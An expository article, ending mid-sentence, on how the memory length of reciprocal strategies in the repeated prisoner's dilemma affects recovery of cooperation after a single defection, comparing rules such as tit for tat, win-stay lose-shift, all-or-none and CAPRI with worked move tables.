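# Memory Length in Reciprocal Strategies and the Recovery of Cooperation after One Defection

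## Repeated games, memory windows and measures of recovery

Direct reciprocity, the tendency to repay others' cooperation, can keep two self-interested parties cooperating where no contract or outside authority binds them. Biologists, economists and computer scientists study it with a simple game that the same two players play repeatedly. In each round, each player cooperates or defects, and may base that choice on earlier rounds. A player's memory length is the number of earlier rounds the player takes into account.

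Memory length starts to matter after a defection. Suppose two players have cooperated for a long time and one of them defects once, on purpose or by mistake. The other must decide whether to retaliate, how hard, and when to stop. A player who looks back ten rounds can still respond to the defection ten rounds later, while a player who looks back one round can respond to it only in the next round. A longer memory can therefore prolong retaliation and slow the return to cooperation, but under some strategies it makes no difference or even speeds the return.

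### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

The game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players independently choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets the reward R, and if both defect, each gets the punishment payoff P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, so defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the other player does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. Most models add the condition 2R > T + S, so that players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, give the most familiar values, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which go back to a 1981 article by Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* gives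 the example of two researchers who meet regularly and each time either share or withhold their results.

The simplest form of the dilemma is the donation game. A player either cooperates, paying a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b > c > 0, or defects, which means doing nothing. The four payoffs are then R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0.

In this version, each act of cooperation adds b − c to the two players' combined payoff, whatever the other player does, so counting the defections in a quarrel is enough to calculate the pair's total loss. In the general prisoner's dilemma, the loss per defection can vary. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the pair earns 6 in a round of mutual cooperation, 5 when one player defects and 2 when both do, so the second defection in a round reduces their combined payoff by three times as much as the first.

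### Repetition, discounting and strategies

If the players know which round is the last, in theory both will defect in every round. In the last round, both defect because no later round remains in which a defection could be punished. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Theorists therefore mostly study games without a known end. After every round there is a probability δ that another follows, so the expected length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or 20 rounds when δ = 0.95. The same δ can also serve as a discount factor. In that case the game never ends, but players value later payoffs less, and a payoff t rounds away has the weight δ^t. Under both interpretations, a delayed punishment deters less than an immediate one. With δ = 0.95, a loss ten rounds after a defection counts about 0.60 as much as an immediate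 loss.

Some of the theory on longer memory omits discounting. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) assumes that players maximise their average payoff per round over infinitely many rounds, and *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) also omits discounting. This simplifies the mathematics but hides recovery speed, because a quarrel of two rounds or two hundred has no effect on an average over infinitely many rounds. Recovery speed affects such payoffs only if defections keep happening at some steady rate, for instance through mistakes.

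A strategy specifies what a player does in any round after any history. It may be unconditional, like always defecting, or conditional, like tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. It may also specify a probability of cooperating instead of a definite move. Models also include implementation errors, in which a player makes the opposite of the intended move.

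### What a memory window contains

The number of possible strategies grows very rapidly as the history gets longer, so researchers restrict what a strategy may depend on, often to a memory window of the last k rounds. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) defines this formally by requiring a strategy to prescribe the same behaviour, including the same probabilities where it randomises, after any two histories that end in the same k rounds of joint moves. Computer scientists distinguish "memory" from "recall", but Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, uses the two words interchangeably, as many game theorists do.

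The experimental design can set the memory window, rather than the player's own memory limits. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a language model plays a thirty-round prisoner's dilemma, and the experimenters show it the payoffs and the ten most recent rounds before each choice, so k = 10.

Two players with the same k can still have very different information, depending partly on whose moves the window covers. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) distinguish reactive players, who remember only the partner's last move, from memory-1 players, who also remember their own. Glynatsi and colleagues extend both ideas to longer windows.

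A player who can see her own past moves can use them to carry information past the edge of the memory window. Grim trigger, for example, cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects forever. It would need unlimited memory if the player could see only the partner's moves, but Rossetti and Hilbe correctly list it with a memory length of 1. A player who cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round will retaliate after one defection, then defect in every later round because she sees her own defection in the round before.

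The other difference is how much detail from the window the rule uses. A pattern rule depends on the exact sequence of moves. A counting rule depends only on how many of the partner's last k moves were defections, and ignores their order. This shrinks the plan enormously, as the number of separate cooperation probabilities it must specify shows:

| What the rule depends on | Probabilities to specify | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
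|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact moves of both players | 4^k | 4 | 64 | 1,048,576 |
| Exact moves of the partner | 2^k | 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Number of defections by the partner | k + 1 | 2 | 4 | 11 |

Even without randomisation, the number of pattern rules covering both players' moves grows too quickly with k for a simulation to try them all. Murase and Baek count 16 for k = 1, 65,536 for k = 2 and about 1.84 × 10^19 for k = 3. Counting rules avoid this problem, but Glynatsi and colleagues point out that the player must still remember the order of the partner's last k moves, because each new round pushes out the oldest move and the player has to know what it was.

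When cooperation is a matter of degree, such as how much effort to put into a joint project, a player can respond to a partner's average behavior. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, use the mean over a window of the partner's k most recent actions. With a longer window, a single drop in cooperation lowers the average less but for more periods. In one of their experiments, the partner's contribution falls from its usual 15 to 5 for one period, which lowers the average to 13 for five periods when k = 5 and to 14 for ten periods when k = 10.

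Some rules cannot be expressed with a memory window of fixed length. *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the example of contrite tit for tat, which depends on the whole history of play. Rossetti and Hilbe describe another, cumulative reciprocity, in which a player keeps a running tally of how often each side has exploited the other and defects once the tally passes a threshold. An old defection continues to count in this tally unless a later imbalance in the other direction cancels it.

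### One defection as a test signal

Rossetti and Hilbe point out that a record of unbroken cooperation fits unconditional cooperation, tit for tat and grim trigger equally well, so it can't distinguish a player who would forgive anything from one who would punish the slightest offence. A single defection separates these strategies because researchers can then measure how the other player responds.

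Researchers who study software that learns to set prices deliberately induce defections to see what follows. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) forces one pricing agent to defect, by setting the price that is best for it given its rival's last price, and then tracks the consequences over a hundred periods. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) warns that some learned pricing rules lead back to the same prices after any disturbance, so their return after a defection is not evidence of punishment followed by forgiveness. A convincing test would compare the response to a defection with the response to some other shock.

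Suppose Bob defects against Alice in round 0. Four measures describe what follows. Depth of retaliation is how far cooperation falls in a given round. Duration is how many rounds retaliation lasts. Total retaliation is the sum of both players' defections, or of the cooperation they withhold, after round 0. Recovery time is the first round after round 0 from which both players keep cooperating.

Suppose Alice defects whenever Bob has defected in either of the last two rounds, a rule that goes by the name of two-tits-for-tat, and suppose Bob returns to cooperation straight after his one defection:

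| Round | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| Alice | C | C | D | D | C | C |

Alice's cooperation falls from 1 to 0 in rounds 1 and 2, so the depth is 1 in each round and 0 afterwards. The duration is two rounds, total retaliation is 2 and recovery time is 3. In the donation game, the retaliation reduces the pair's combined payoff by 2(b − c), in addition to the b − c lost through Bob's own defection.

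The measures can rank the same two responses differently. Suppose Alice instead lowers her probability of cooperating from 1 to 0.75 for four rounds. The depth is now only 0.25, the duration is four rounds, and the expected total retaliation is 1. A player who defects outright for one round and then stops also has a total of 1. Bob may barely notice Alice's response and will certainly notice the outright defection, but the defection is over by round 2, while Alice's response lasts until round 5. The defection is harsher, and Alice's response is slower to end. Ordinary words blur this distinction, and it helps to have a separate word for not retaliating at all. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, call a strategy "lenient" if it does not retaliate for the first defection. Forgiveness concerns whether a player who has already retaliated then stops.

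### When the defector reciprocates too

That example assumed that Bob defected once and then kept cooperating through two rounds of punishment. This is the one-sided case. Pant and Yu's experiment also belongs here, since their defector goes back to contributing 15 whatever the partner does. In the one-sided case, any rule that depends only on the partner's moves and always cooperates when the window shows no defection must return to cooperation no later than round k + 1, because Bob's defection is visible to Alice only in rounds 1 to k.

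In the two-sided case Bob follows a reciprocal rule of his own, and he sees Alice's retaliation as a defection to answer. Give him the same two-round rule as Alice:

| Round | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | C | D | C | D | D | D |
| Alice | C | C | D | D | D | D |

By the end of round 2, each player's window holds a defection by the other that is unrelated to round 0. Each retaliation then adds a new defection to the other player's window, so neither player ever cooperates again. The rule and the window are the same as before, but cooperation now never recovers, whereas the recovery time was previously 3. Retaliation that answers earlier retaliation is called an echo. Whether an echo dies away depends on the reply strength g, which is the average number of defections that each defection provokes.

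Players with k = 2 can avoid this. Tit for two tats also has a two-round window, but a player who follows it defects only after the other player has defected twice in a row. If both players use it, Bob's single defection provokes no retaliation and recovery time is 1.

The published results give good reason not to apply conclusions from the one-sided case to the two-sided one, although people often do. Pant and Yu put the recovery time for their moving-average rule between k and 2k periods, where k is the window length, so a longer window means slower forgiveness almost by definition. Murase and Baek let both players use the same rule and found something close to the reverse. They searched for strategies that restore cooperation after a rare mistake and never let the partner come out ahead in the long run. In the quickest recovery these strategies allow after a mistake by Bob, Alice defects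 once in round 1 while Bob cooperates, and both cooperate again in round 2. This requires a window of at least three rounds, because Bob needs enough of the record, including his own moves, to recognise Alice's defection as the answer to his mistake and let it pass.

So we need to ask separately for each kind of rule whether a longer window slows recovery, first against a defector who returns to cooperation and then against one who retaliates.

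## Rules that answer exact patterns of recent moves

A pattern rule specifies a reply to each sequence of moves that can fill the memory window, so it can use all the information in that window. Even among rules with the same k, cooperation may return immediately after one defection, return after a few rounds, or never return. Unless stated otherwise, both players below follow the same rule, and Bob defects once, in round 0.

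### One round of memory

A player with k = 1 sees one of four results: both players cooperated (CC), only the partner defected (CD), only the player herself defected (DC), or both defected (DD). A rule without randomisation fixes one move for each result, so there are 16 such rules. Tit for tat plays C, D, C, D after the four results in that order, copying the partner's last move. Grim trigger (grim) plays C, D, D, D. Win-stay lose-shift plays C, D, D, C, so it cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round. It gets its name because the player repeats her move after a good payoff (T or R) and changes it after a poor one (P or S).

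| Rule | Player | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Bob | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| | Alice | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| Grim | Bob | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| | Alice | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Bob | C | D | D | C | C | C |
| | Alice | C | C | D | C | C | C |

Under tit for tat, each defection provokes exactly one more, so the reply strength g is 1 and the players take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. In the donation game, the pair loses b − c in every round, half of what they would earn together from mutual cooperation. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by accident, mutual cooperation returns, but if the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects by accident, both defect from then on.

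Tit for tat won both of the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980 despite this weakness, the second against 62 other entries. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the second tournament 25,000 times with the surviving Fortran programs, and tit for tat won 63% of the reruns. Another 31% went to a program by Otto Borufsen, which plays much like tit for tat but uses a longer record of moves and has extra steps for escaping alternating defections and mutual defection.

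Grim and win-stay lose-shift produce the same moves in round 1. Alice defects because Bob defected, and Bob defects again because his memory window includes his own defection. The two rules differ only in their reply to mutual defection, after which grim defects again and win-stay lose-shift cooperates. Under win-stay lose-shift, both players therefore return to cooperation at the same time, with a recovery time of 2 and total retaliation of 2.

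If Bob instead goes back to cooperating whatever Alice does, tit for tat has Alice retaliate once, and cooperation returns in round 2. Under win-stay lose-shift, cooperation never returns. Alice defects in round 1 while Bob cooperates, which earns her the temptation payoff, so she keeps defecting. Although both strategies look back only one round, tit for tat restores cooperation when only Alice uses it but not when both players do, while win-stay lose-shift does the reverse.

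Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, calculated how often each of the 16 deterministic rules with one round of memory cooperates with a copy of itself in the long run when mistakes are very rare. The rate is one half for tit for tat, zero for grim and one for win-stay lose-shift. The only other rules that reach full cooperation are to cooperate always and to cooperate unless both players defected in the last round. Neither retaliates against a partner who defects alone, and neither is stable. Win-stay lose-shift is therefore the only one of the 16 rules that both retaliates and recovers full cooperation.

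Win-stay lose-shift's recovery also depends on the players moving at the same time. If they take turns, a player using this rule cooperates only when her last move and her partner's were the same. A single D after a run of Cs then leads to D, C, D, D, C, D, D, C without end. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports this failure and describes a strategy, Forgiver, that recovers from an accidental defection in three rounds when players alternate. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, when mistakes are possible, every stable cooperative k = 1 rule in the alternating game requires some randomness. The rest of this section concerns simultaneous moves.

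Randomness also repairs tit for tat in the simultaneous game. A player using generous tit for tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but answers a defection with another one only with probability g, and forgives it with probability 1 − g. Alice defects in round 1 with probability g. If she does, Bob defects in round 2 with probability g, so the chance that the quarrel gets that far is g². In round t the chance of a defection is g^t, and the expected total retaliation is

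g + g² + g³ + … = g/(1 − g).

The quarrel ends the first time a player forgives, so the recovery time is one more than the number of retaliations. Its average is 1/(1 − g), where g is the probability of retaliation. With g = 0.5, the players can expect one further defection and a recovery time of 2. With g = 0.9, they can expect nine further defections and a recovery time of 10, and about one quarrel in three is still going in round 10. As g approaches 1, both averages grow without limit and the rule approaches tit for tat. The average recovery time can therefore range from one round to infinity with a memory of only one round.

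### Two rounds, read in opposite ways

With k = 2, the second round of memory can remove tit for tat's echo or double it. Tit for two tats defects only if the other player defected in both of the last two rounds, so Bob's single defection draws no retaliation. Two tits for a tat defects if the other player defected in either round, so both players defect in every round from round 2 on, whereas tit for tat players would take turns defecting.

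Tit for two tats also limits the damage from two defections in a row. If Bob defects in rounds 0 and 1, Alice retaliates only in round 2. Bob sees only one defection and keeps cooperating, and both cooperate from round 3. A partner can exploit this patience, for instance by defecting in every other round.

### All-or-none rules

Win-stay lose-shift extends naturally to longer windows. In *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014) simulated groups whose members could contribute to a common pool, and found that evolution favoured members who cooperate only after a round in which everyone did the same thing. They called this strategy all-or-none, and with two players it is the same as win-stay lose-shift.

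Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, extended it to any window. A player following the all-or-none rule with window k cooperates only if, in each of the last k rounds, both players made the same move, whether that was C or D. With k = 2 the moves are:

| Round | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | C | D | D | D | C | C |
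| Alice | C | C | D | D | C | C |

Round 0 is a mismatch, and a mismatch looks the same to both players. Alice and Bob therefore make the same decision in every later round, even though only one of them defected in round 0. They both defect until round 0 drops out of the window, which takes k rounds, so recovery time is k + 1 and total retaliation is 2k. For the same reason, the players return to cooperation within k + 1 rounds after any history.

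The long mutual defection makes the rule stable. Suppose Alice follows it and Bob considers defecting once in the donation game. In round 0 he gets b instead of b − c, a gain of c. In each of the next k rounds he gets 0 instead of b − c. He can't shorten this phase by cooperating early, because that would cost him c, bring him nothing while Alice defects, and create a new mismatch that starts the count again. Defecting once therefore doesn't pay if

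c ≤ k(b − c), which is the same as b/c ≥ (k + 1)/k.

The same condition applies if Bob defects in every round. Alice would defect for k rounds, cooperate once because their moves had matched in all k, and be exploited. Bob would collect b once every k + 1 rounds, an average of b/(k + 1) per round. This exceeds the b − c per round from steady cooperation only if b/c is below (k + 1)/k. In a general prisoner's dilemma the condition becomes k ≥ (T − R)/(R − P), and with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 a window of one round is just long enough.

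| k | Lowest b/c at which the rule is stable | Recovery time | Total retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 11 | 20 |

A longer window sustains cooperation at lower benefits but slows recovery. Each increase of 1 in k adds one round and two defections to the recovery, while the reduction in the required ratio shrinks quickly. Going from k = 1 to k = 2 lowers the ratio by 0.5, and going from k = 5 to k = 10 lowers it by only 0.1. Discounting makes the reduction smaller still, because the later rounds of mutual defection weigh less in Bob's decision.

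The slow recovery in this table comes from how Hilbe and colleagues set up the problem, not from longer memory itself. They required a rule to keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, to restore cooperation within k + 1 rounds, and to have the victim of a one-sided defection defect for at least the next k rounds. They proved that any rule meeting all three requirements is equivalent to the all-or-none rule with window k. The third requirement ties the length of retaliation to k. A player who can remember ten rounds can still follow the k = 1 version and return to cooperation in round 2, as long as b/c is at least 2.

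Hilbe and colleagues call the retaliation requirement rather restrictive, and they also tested every rule with k = 2 and no randomness without imposing it. With a 1% chance of error per move, they found eleven cooperative rules against which every other rule in the set earns strictly less. Four are equivalent to the all-or-none rule with k = 2, four to win-stay lose-shift (k = 1), and three are delayed versions of win-stay lose-shift. The k = 2 group needs a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.53, compared with 2.04 for the k = 1 group, but its players cooperate with each other slightly less at that error rate, 95% of the time compared with 97%.

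The delayed rules separate recovery time from total retaliation, which are linked in the table above. Under the simplest delayed rule, a player ignores the last round and cooperates only if the moves matched in the round before it. After Bob's defection, both players cooperate in round 1, defect in round 2, and cooperate from round 3 on. Recovery time is 3, as for the all-or-none rule with k = 2, but total retaliation is 2 instead of 4. The second round of memory postpones the punishment without adding to it, so the rule is stable only at a ratio of about 2, like win-stay lose-shift.

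A one-round window can also protect against constant defectors as well as a long one. Hilbe and colleagues point out that a player with a one-round window can match the protection of an all-or-none rule with window k if she always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability 1/(k + 1). She then retaliates against a constant defector for k rounds on average, and the threshold b/c > (k + 1)/k is the same. This is generous tit for tat with g = k/(k + 1), so the formulas above apply. The average recovery time is k + 1, the same as for the all-or-none rule, and expected total retaliation is k, half as much. On this comparison the long window appears to have no advantage. But Hilbe and colleagues argue that unconditional cooperators can gradually replace the generous players, since the two do equally well together, and that unconditional cooperators then let defectors in. All-or-none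 players resist this replacement because they exploit unconditional cooperators.

The all-or-none rule has a more practical weakness, which is that both players need the same k. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, found that pairs with different windows fail to reach mutual cooperation, and that their cooperation rate can fall close to zero. Following the moves shows why. Here Alice has k = 2 and Bob has k = 3:

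| Round | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob (k = 3) | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| Alice (k = 2) | C | C | D | D | C | D | D | C |

Alice cooperates in round 3, one round before Bob is ready to. He defects, and this new mismatch restarts both counts. Alice cooperates every third round after that, but Bob never cooperates again.

Zhang and Lin's team proposed a tally as a remedy. Each player adds one point for every matching round, up to a ceiling, and cooperates only at the ceiling. A mismatch at the ceiling resets the tally to zero, but a player below the ceiling loses only one point for a mismatch. After a single defection between players with the same ceiling, the tally gives the same moves as an all-or-none rule whose k equals that ceiling, and the stability condition is the same. The two rules differ when a mismatch interrupts recovery.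 If Alice's ceiling is 2 and Bob's is 3, her early cooperation in round 3 takes one point off Bob's tally instead of resetting it to zero, and both cooperate from round 6.

Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, changed the all-or-none rule in another way, so that a longer record speeds recovery. A player first waits for k matching rounds, as under the plain rule. After t more matching rounds, she tolerates a single mismatch and goes on cooperating, but the partner must build up another t matching rounds before she will overlook a second one. Between two such players with a long cooperative past, Bob's defection draws no retaliation and recovery time is 1. If he defects again too soon, the usual k rounds of mutual defection follow. The older rounds therefore count in Bob's favour, whereas under the plain rule they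 can only count against him.

### The search through three-round rules

All-or-none players let a defector keep his gain. In the donation game, when Bob defects against Alice in round 0, he gets b and she gets −c. Both then get 0 for k rounds and b − c in each round after that, so Bob stays b + c ahead. If he defects constantly, he repeats that gain every k + 1 rounds. Murase and Baek ruled this out by searching only for friendly rivals, their name for rules that restore cooperation after rare mistakes and never let an opponent come out ahead in the long run.

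The conditions are hard to meet together because one requires forgiveness and the other firmness, and no rule with k = 1 meets both. Among rules with k = 2, there are 7,639 that restore cooperation and 2,144 that keep every opponent from getting ahead, but only eight do both. There are far too many k = 3 rules to play against one another, so Murase and Baek tested the conditions directly. They treated each of the 64 possible three-round records as a point on a map, with Alice's rule and Bob's free choice determining which record can follow which. Any long game consists of loops on this map. If there is no loop in which Bob defects alone more often than Alice does, no opponent can beat her over time, however much he remembers.

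The supercomputer search found 7,018,265,885,034 friendly rivals, or about one rule in 2.6 million, compared with one in 8,192 for k = 2. Murase and Baek then added a third condition, that a player must earn more than a partner who cooperates unconditionally. This prevents unconditional cooperators from slowly replacing players who use the rule, as happens with generous tit for tat. Adding this condition left 4,261,844,305,281 rules.

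These rules do not agree on how to recover from one defection. Murase and Baek counted 839 different sequences of moves between Bob's mistake and the return of mutual cooperation. The five most common cover almost 59% of the rules:

| Bob, from round 0 | Alice, from round 0 | Recovery time | Total retaliation | Share of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D C C | C D C | 2 | 1 | 21.3% |
| D C D C | C D D C | 3 | 3 | 12.2% |
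| D D C C | C D D C | 3 | 3 | 10.3% |
| D C C D C | C D C D C | 4 | 3 | 9.6% |
| D C C D D C | C D C D D C | 5 | 5 | 5.3% |

Although all these players have the same memory window and meet the same strict conditions, recovery takes from two to five rounds in these five sequences alone. In the last two sequences, both players cooperate in round 2 and then return to mutual defection, so a single round of mutual cooperation is weak evidence that cooperation will last.

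The quick recovery in the top row needs a window of at least three rounds. It is the most common sequence and also the shortest possible, because Alice must defect at least once or Bob could exploit her. A longer window therefore cannot improve on it.

### Remembering one's own fault

Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, searched the rules that use the last two rounds (k = 2) and found a strategy they named TFT-ATFT, for tit for tat and anti-tit-for-tat. This rule and its variants are the only friendly rivals with k = 2. A player normally plays tit for tat. If her last move was a mistake, she switches to doing the opposite of her partner's last move. She returns to tit for tat once both players cooperate again, or if the partner defects against her cooperation twice in a row.

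The rule needs a memory of two rounds because a player who remembers only the last round cannot tell whether her move in it was correct. Under tit for tat, that move should have copied her partner's move in the round before, so she has to compare the two to know that she was at fault.

The third row of the table shows the moves after Bob defects by mistake. In round 1, Bob does the opposite of Alice's last move, which was C, so he defects a second time, while Alice retaliates for his first defection. In round 2, he responds to her defection by cooperating, while she retaliates for his second defection. In round 3, he cooperates again and she copies his earlier cooperation, which restores mutual cooperation. Recovery time is 3 and total retaliation is 3.

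Bob's second defection lets him recognize in round 2 that he made a mistake. If he cooperated instead, his two-round record would show his own moves as D, C and Alice's as C, D. That record fits his mistake followed by her punishment, but it fits equally well a game in which Bob defected in justified retaliation, returned to cooperation, and then suffered an unprovoked defection from Alice. To protect himself in the second case he has to retaliate, and Yi and colleagues show that the players would then alternate just as under tit for tat. A player correctly following tit for tat can never defect twice in a row when the other player cooperated in the first of the two rounds. When Bob sees this pattern in his record in round 2, he knows that he is at fault and should accept the punishment.

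Could the players agree to read the ambiguous record generously and cooperate anyway? Murase and Baek show how Bob could exploit that:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | D | C | D | C |
| Alice | C | D | C | C |

Bob defects in round 0, accepts his punishment in round 1, and defects again in round 2. In round 3, Alice's two-round window contains her own defection followed by Bob's. She would see the same pattern if she had defected by mistake and he had punished her, so she accepts his defection and cooperates. Bob can repeat this cycle every four rounds and finish b + c ahead of Alice each time. With a three-round window, Alice would also see that Bob defected first, in round 0. She would know that her own defection was the punishment and would have no reason to accept his second defection.

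Remembering a third round therefore lets both players recall the offence and the reply together, so Bob no longer needs the extra defection to show that he was at fault. Yi and colleagues had thought that a three-round memory might shorten the recovery, but expected such changes to have only minor effects on overall performance. After a single defection, the effect is substantial, reducing retaliatory defections from three to one.

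Murase and Baek picked out one rule that uses the short path and called it CAPRI, after the initials of its five parts:

- Cooperate after mutual cooperation.
- Accept punishment after defecting by mistake, by cooperating while the partner retaliates and afterwards.
- Punish a partner who breaks mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate.
- Recover from mutual defection as soon as either player cooperates.
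- In all other cases, defect.

Accepting punishment also explains why one retaliation can be enough at any benefit-to-cost ratio, whereas an all-or-none player with k = 3 needs three. A round of mutual defection gives Bob 0, which is b − c less than he would get from mutual cooperation. A round in which he cooperates and Alice defects gives him −c, which is b less. Since b is larger than c, this one round more than cancels the c he gained by defecting. Over rounds 0 and 1 Bob gets b and then −c, and Alice gets −c and then b, so they come out even. TFT-ATFT players also come out even, but each loses 2(b − c) compared with uninterrupted cooperation, while a CAPRI player loses b − c.

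Bob accepts the punishment because refusing is worse. If he defects in both round 0 and round 1, none of the first four parts of CAPRI applies, and both players defect from round 2 until one of them cooperates, perhaps by accident. The "recover" part then returns both to cooperation in the next round. This is why Murase and Baek describe CAPRI as closer to grim than to tit for tat. A CAPRI pair recovers from one defection in the shortest time that protection against exploitation allows, but may not recover from two in a row for a very long time. A pair of all-or-none players with the same three-round window recovers more slowly from one defection, taking four rounds, but never needs more than four after any sequence of mistakes, provided that no new mistake interrupts them.

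Bob could also track whether he is at fault without remembering the exact sequence of recent moves. Contrite tit for tat does this by giving each player a good or bad standing. A player who defects without justification falls into bad standing and regains good standing by cooperating. A player in good standing may defect against one in bad standing without losing good standing. After Bob's mistake, he cooperates in round 1 while Alice retaliates, and both cooperate from round 2, as they do under CAPRI. This rule can't be expressed in terms of a fixed number of recent moves, but Murase and Baek (2019) show in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* that a player following it has to remember only which of four states the pair is in: both in good standing, both in bad standing, only Alice in good standing, or only Bob in good standing.

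## Rules that answer the number of recent defections

A player who uses a counting rule looks only at the number of defections in her partner's last k moves. Unlike a CAPRI player, she cannot tell an offence from a punishment, but the mathematics is simple enough to work out the effect of every window length k.

Glynatsi and colleagues asked which of these rules are partner strategies. A player with a partner strategy never defects first, and no opponent can do better against her than by always cooperating. In the donation game without discounting, the second requirement is a comparison of two frequencies. Suppose that in the long run Alice defects in a share d_A of rounds and Bob in a share d_B. Bob receives b whenever Alice cooperates and pays c whenever he does, so he averages b(1 − d_A) − c(1 − d_B) per round. This is no more than the b − c he would get from steady cooperation if

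d_A ≥ (c/b) d_B.

Alice must therefore defect at least c/b times as often as Bob, whatever he does. If b/c = 3, one defection for every three of his is enough, because Bob gains only c each time he defects and loses b each time Alice does.

### Which opponents to test

Bob could have a much longer memory than Alice, respond to her moves in complicated ways, or randomise. Testing Alice's rule against every such opponent is impossible, but most of those tests would be redundant.

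Suppose Alice's rule depends only on Bob's last k moves, as any counting rule does. Her next move then depends on Bob's moves and on chance, but never on her own earlier moves. Bob therefore gains nothing by reacting to her moves, because they don't influence what she does later. Glynatsi and colleagues prove this by constructing a simpler opponent who ignores Alice's moves and looks only at his own last k moves. After each possible record of those moves, he cooperates as often as Bob does after the same record. In the long run, each combination of moves occurs as often as it does when Alice plays Bob, so both players' payoffs are the same.

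They also illustrated the result by matching one k = 2 rule with many random opponents. Opponents who saw only their own last two moves could reach the same range of payoffs as those who saw both players' moves, but opponents who saw only the other player's moves could not.

Bob does not need to randomise either. His average payoff is a ratio of two expressions, each linear in any one of his cooperation probabilities. As he raises one of these probabilities from 0 to 1, his payoff therefore only rises, only falls or stays the same, so he can set that probability to 0 or 1 without loss. That leaves 16 opponents to test for k = 2 and 256 for k = 3. Each eventually repeats a fixed sequence of moves, because there are only 2^k possible records and the same record always leads to the same next move.

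William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that an opponent gains nothing by remembering more rounds than a player with a fixed memory window. Zeleny, Levinsky and Neyman (2020), in *Should I Remember more than you??*, extended this to other games and to discounted payoffs. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025), in *Can I afford to remember less than you?*, proved that in the donation game Bob needs less memory than Alice, because his own last k − 1 moves are enough for a best response. They cut any repeating sequence that requires him to remember all k moves into two shorter ones. His payoff from the long sequence is a weighted average of his payoffs from the short ones, so at least one of them does as well. For k = 3 this reduces the number of opponents to check from 256 to 16.

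### The conditions for k = 2

For k = 2, Bob needs to remember only his own last move, which leaves three sequences: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate. Write p_CD for Alice's probability of cooperating when Bob cooperated two rounds ago and defected in the last round, and p_CC, p_DC and p_DD in the same way. Her rule is a partner strategy exactly when

p_CC = 1, (p_CD + p_DC)/2 ≤ 1 − c/(2b), and p_DD ≤ 1 − c/b.

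The last condition applies when Bob always defects. Alice then always sees DD and must defect with probability at least c/b. The middle condition applies when Bob alternates between cooperating and defecting. Alice then sees CD and DC in turn, and because Bob defects half the time, she must defect with an average probability of at least c/(2b).

Only the average of p_CD and p_DC matters, so Alice can choose when to reply. With b/c = 3, all three of these rules just meet the conditions:

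| Rule | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD | When Alice may retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous tit for tat | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | Round 1 |
| Delayed generous tit for tat | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Round 2 |
| Counting rule | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | Rounds 1 and 2 |

If Bob defects only in round 0, Alice sees CD in round 1 and DC in round 2. Under each rule, her expected number of retaliations is one third. In the delayed version of generous tit for tat, a player responds only to what her partner did exactly k rounds ago, for any chosen k. Generous tit for tat itself is the case k = 1.

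### The condition for any k

With k = 3, Alice has to withstand five sequences: D, CD, CCD, CDD and CCDD, each repeated without end. The same principle covers all five. Averaged over the sequence, her probability of defecting must be at least c/b times the share of defections in it. For larger k the list of sequences soon becomes unmanageable for pattern rules, but for counting rules Glynatsi and colleagues found a single condition that holds for every k. When the window contains j defections, the player must defect with a probability of at least

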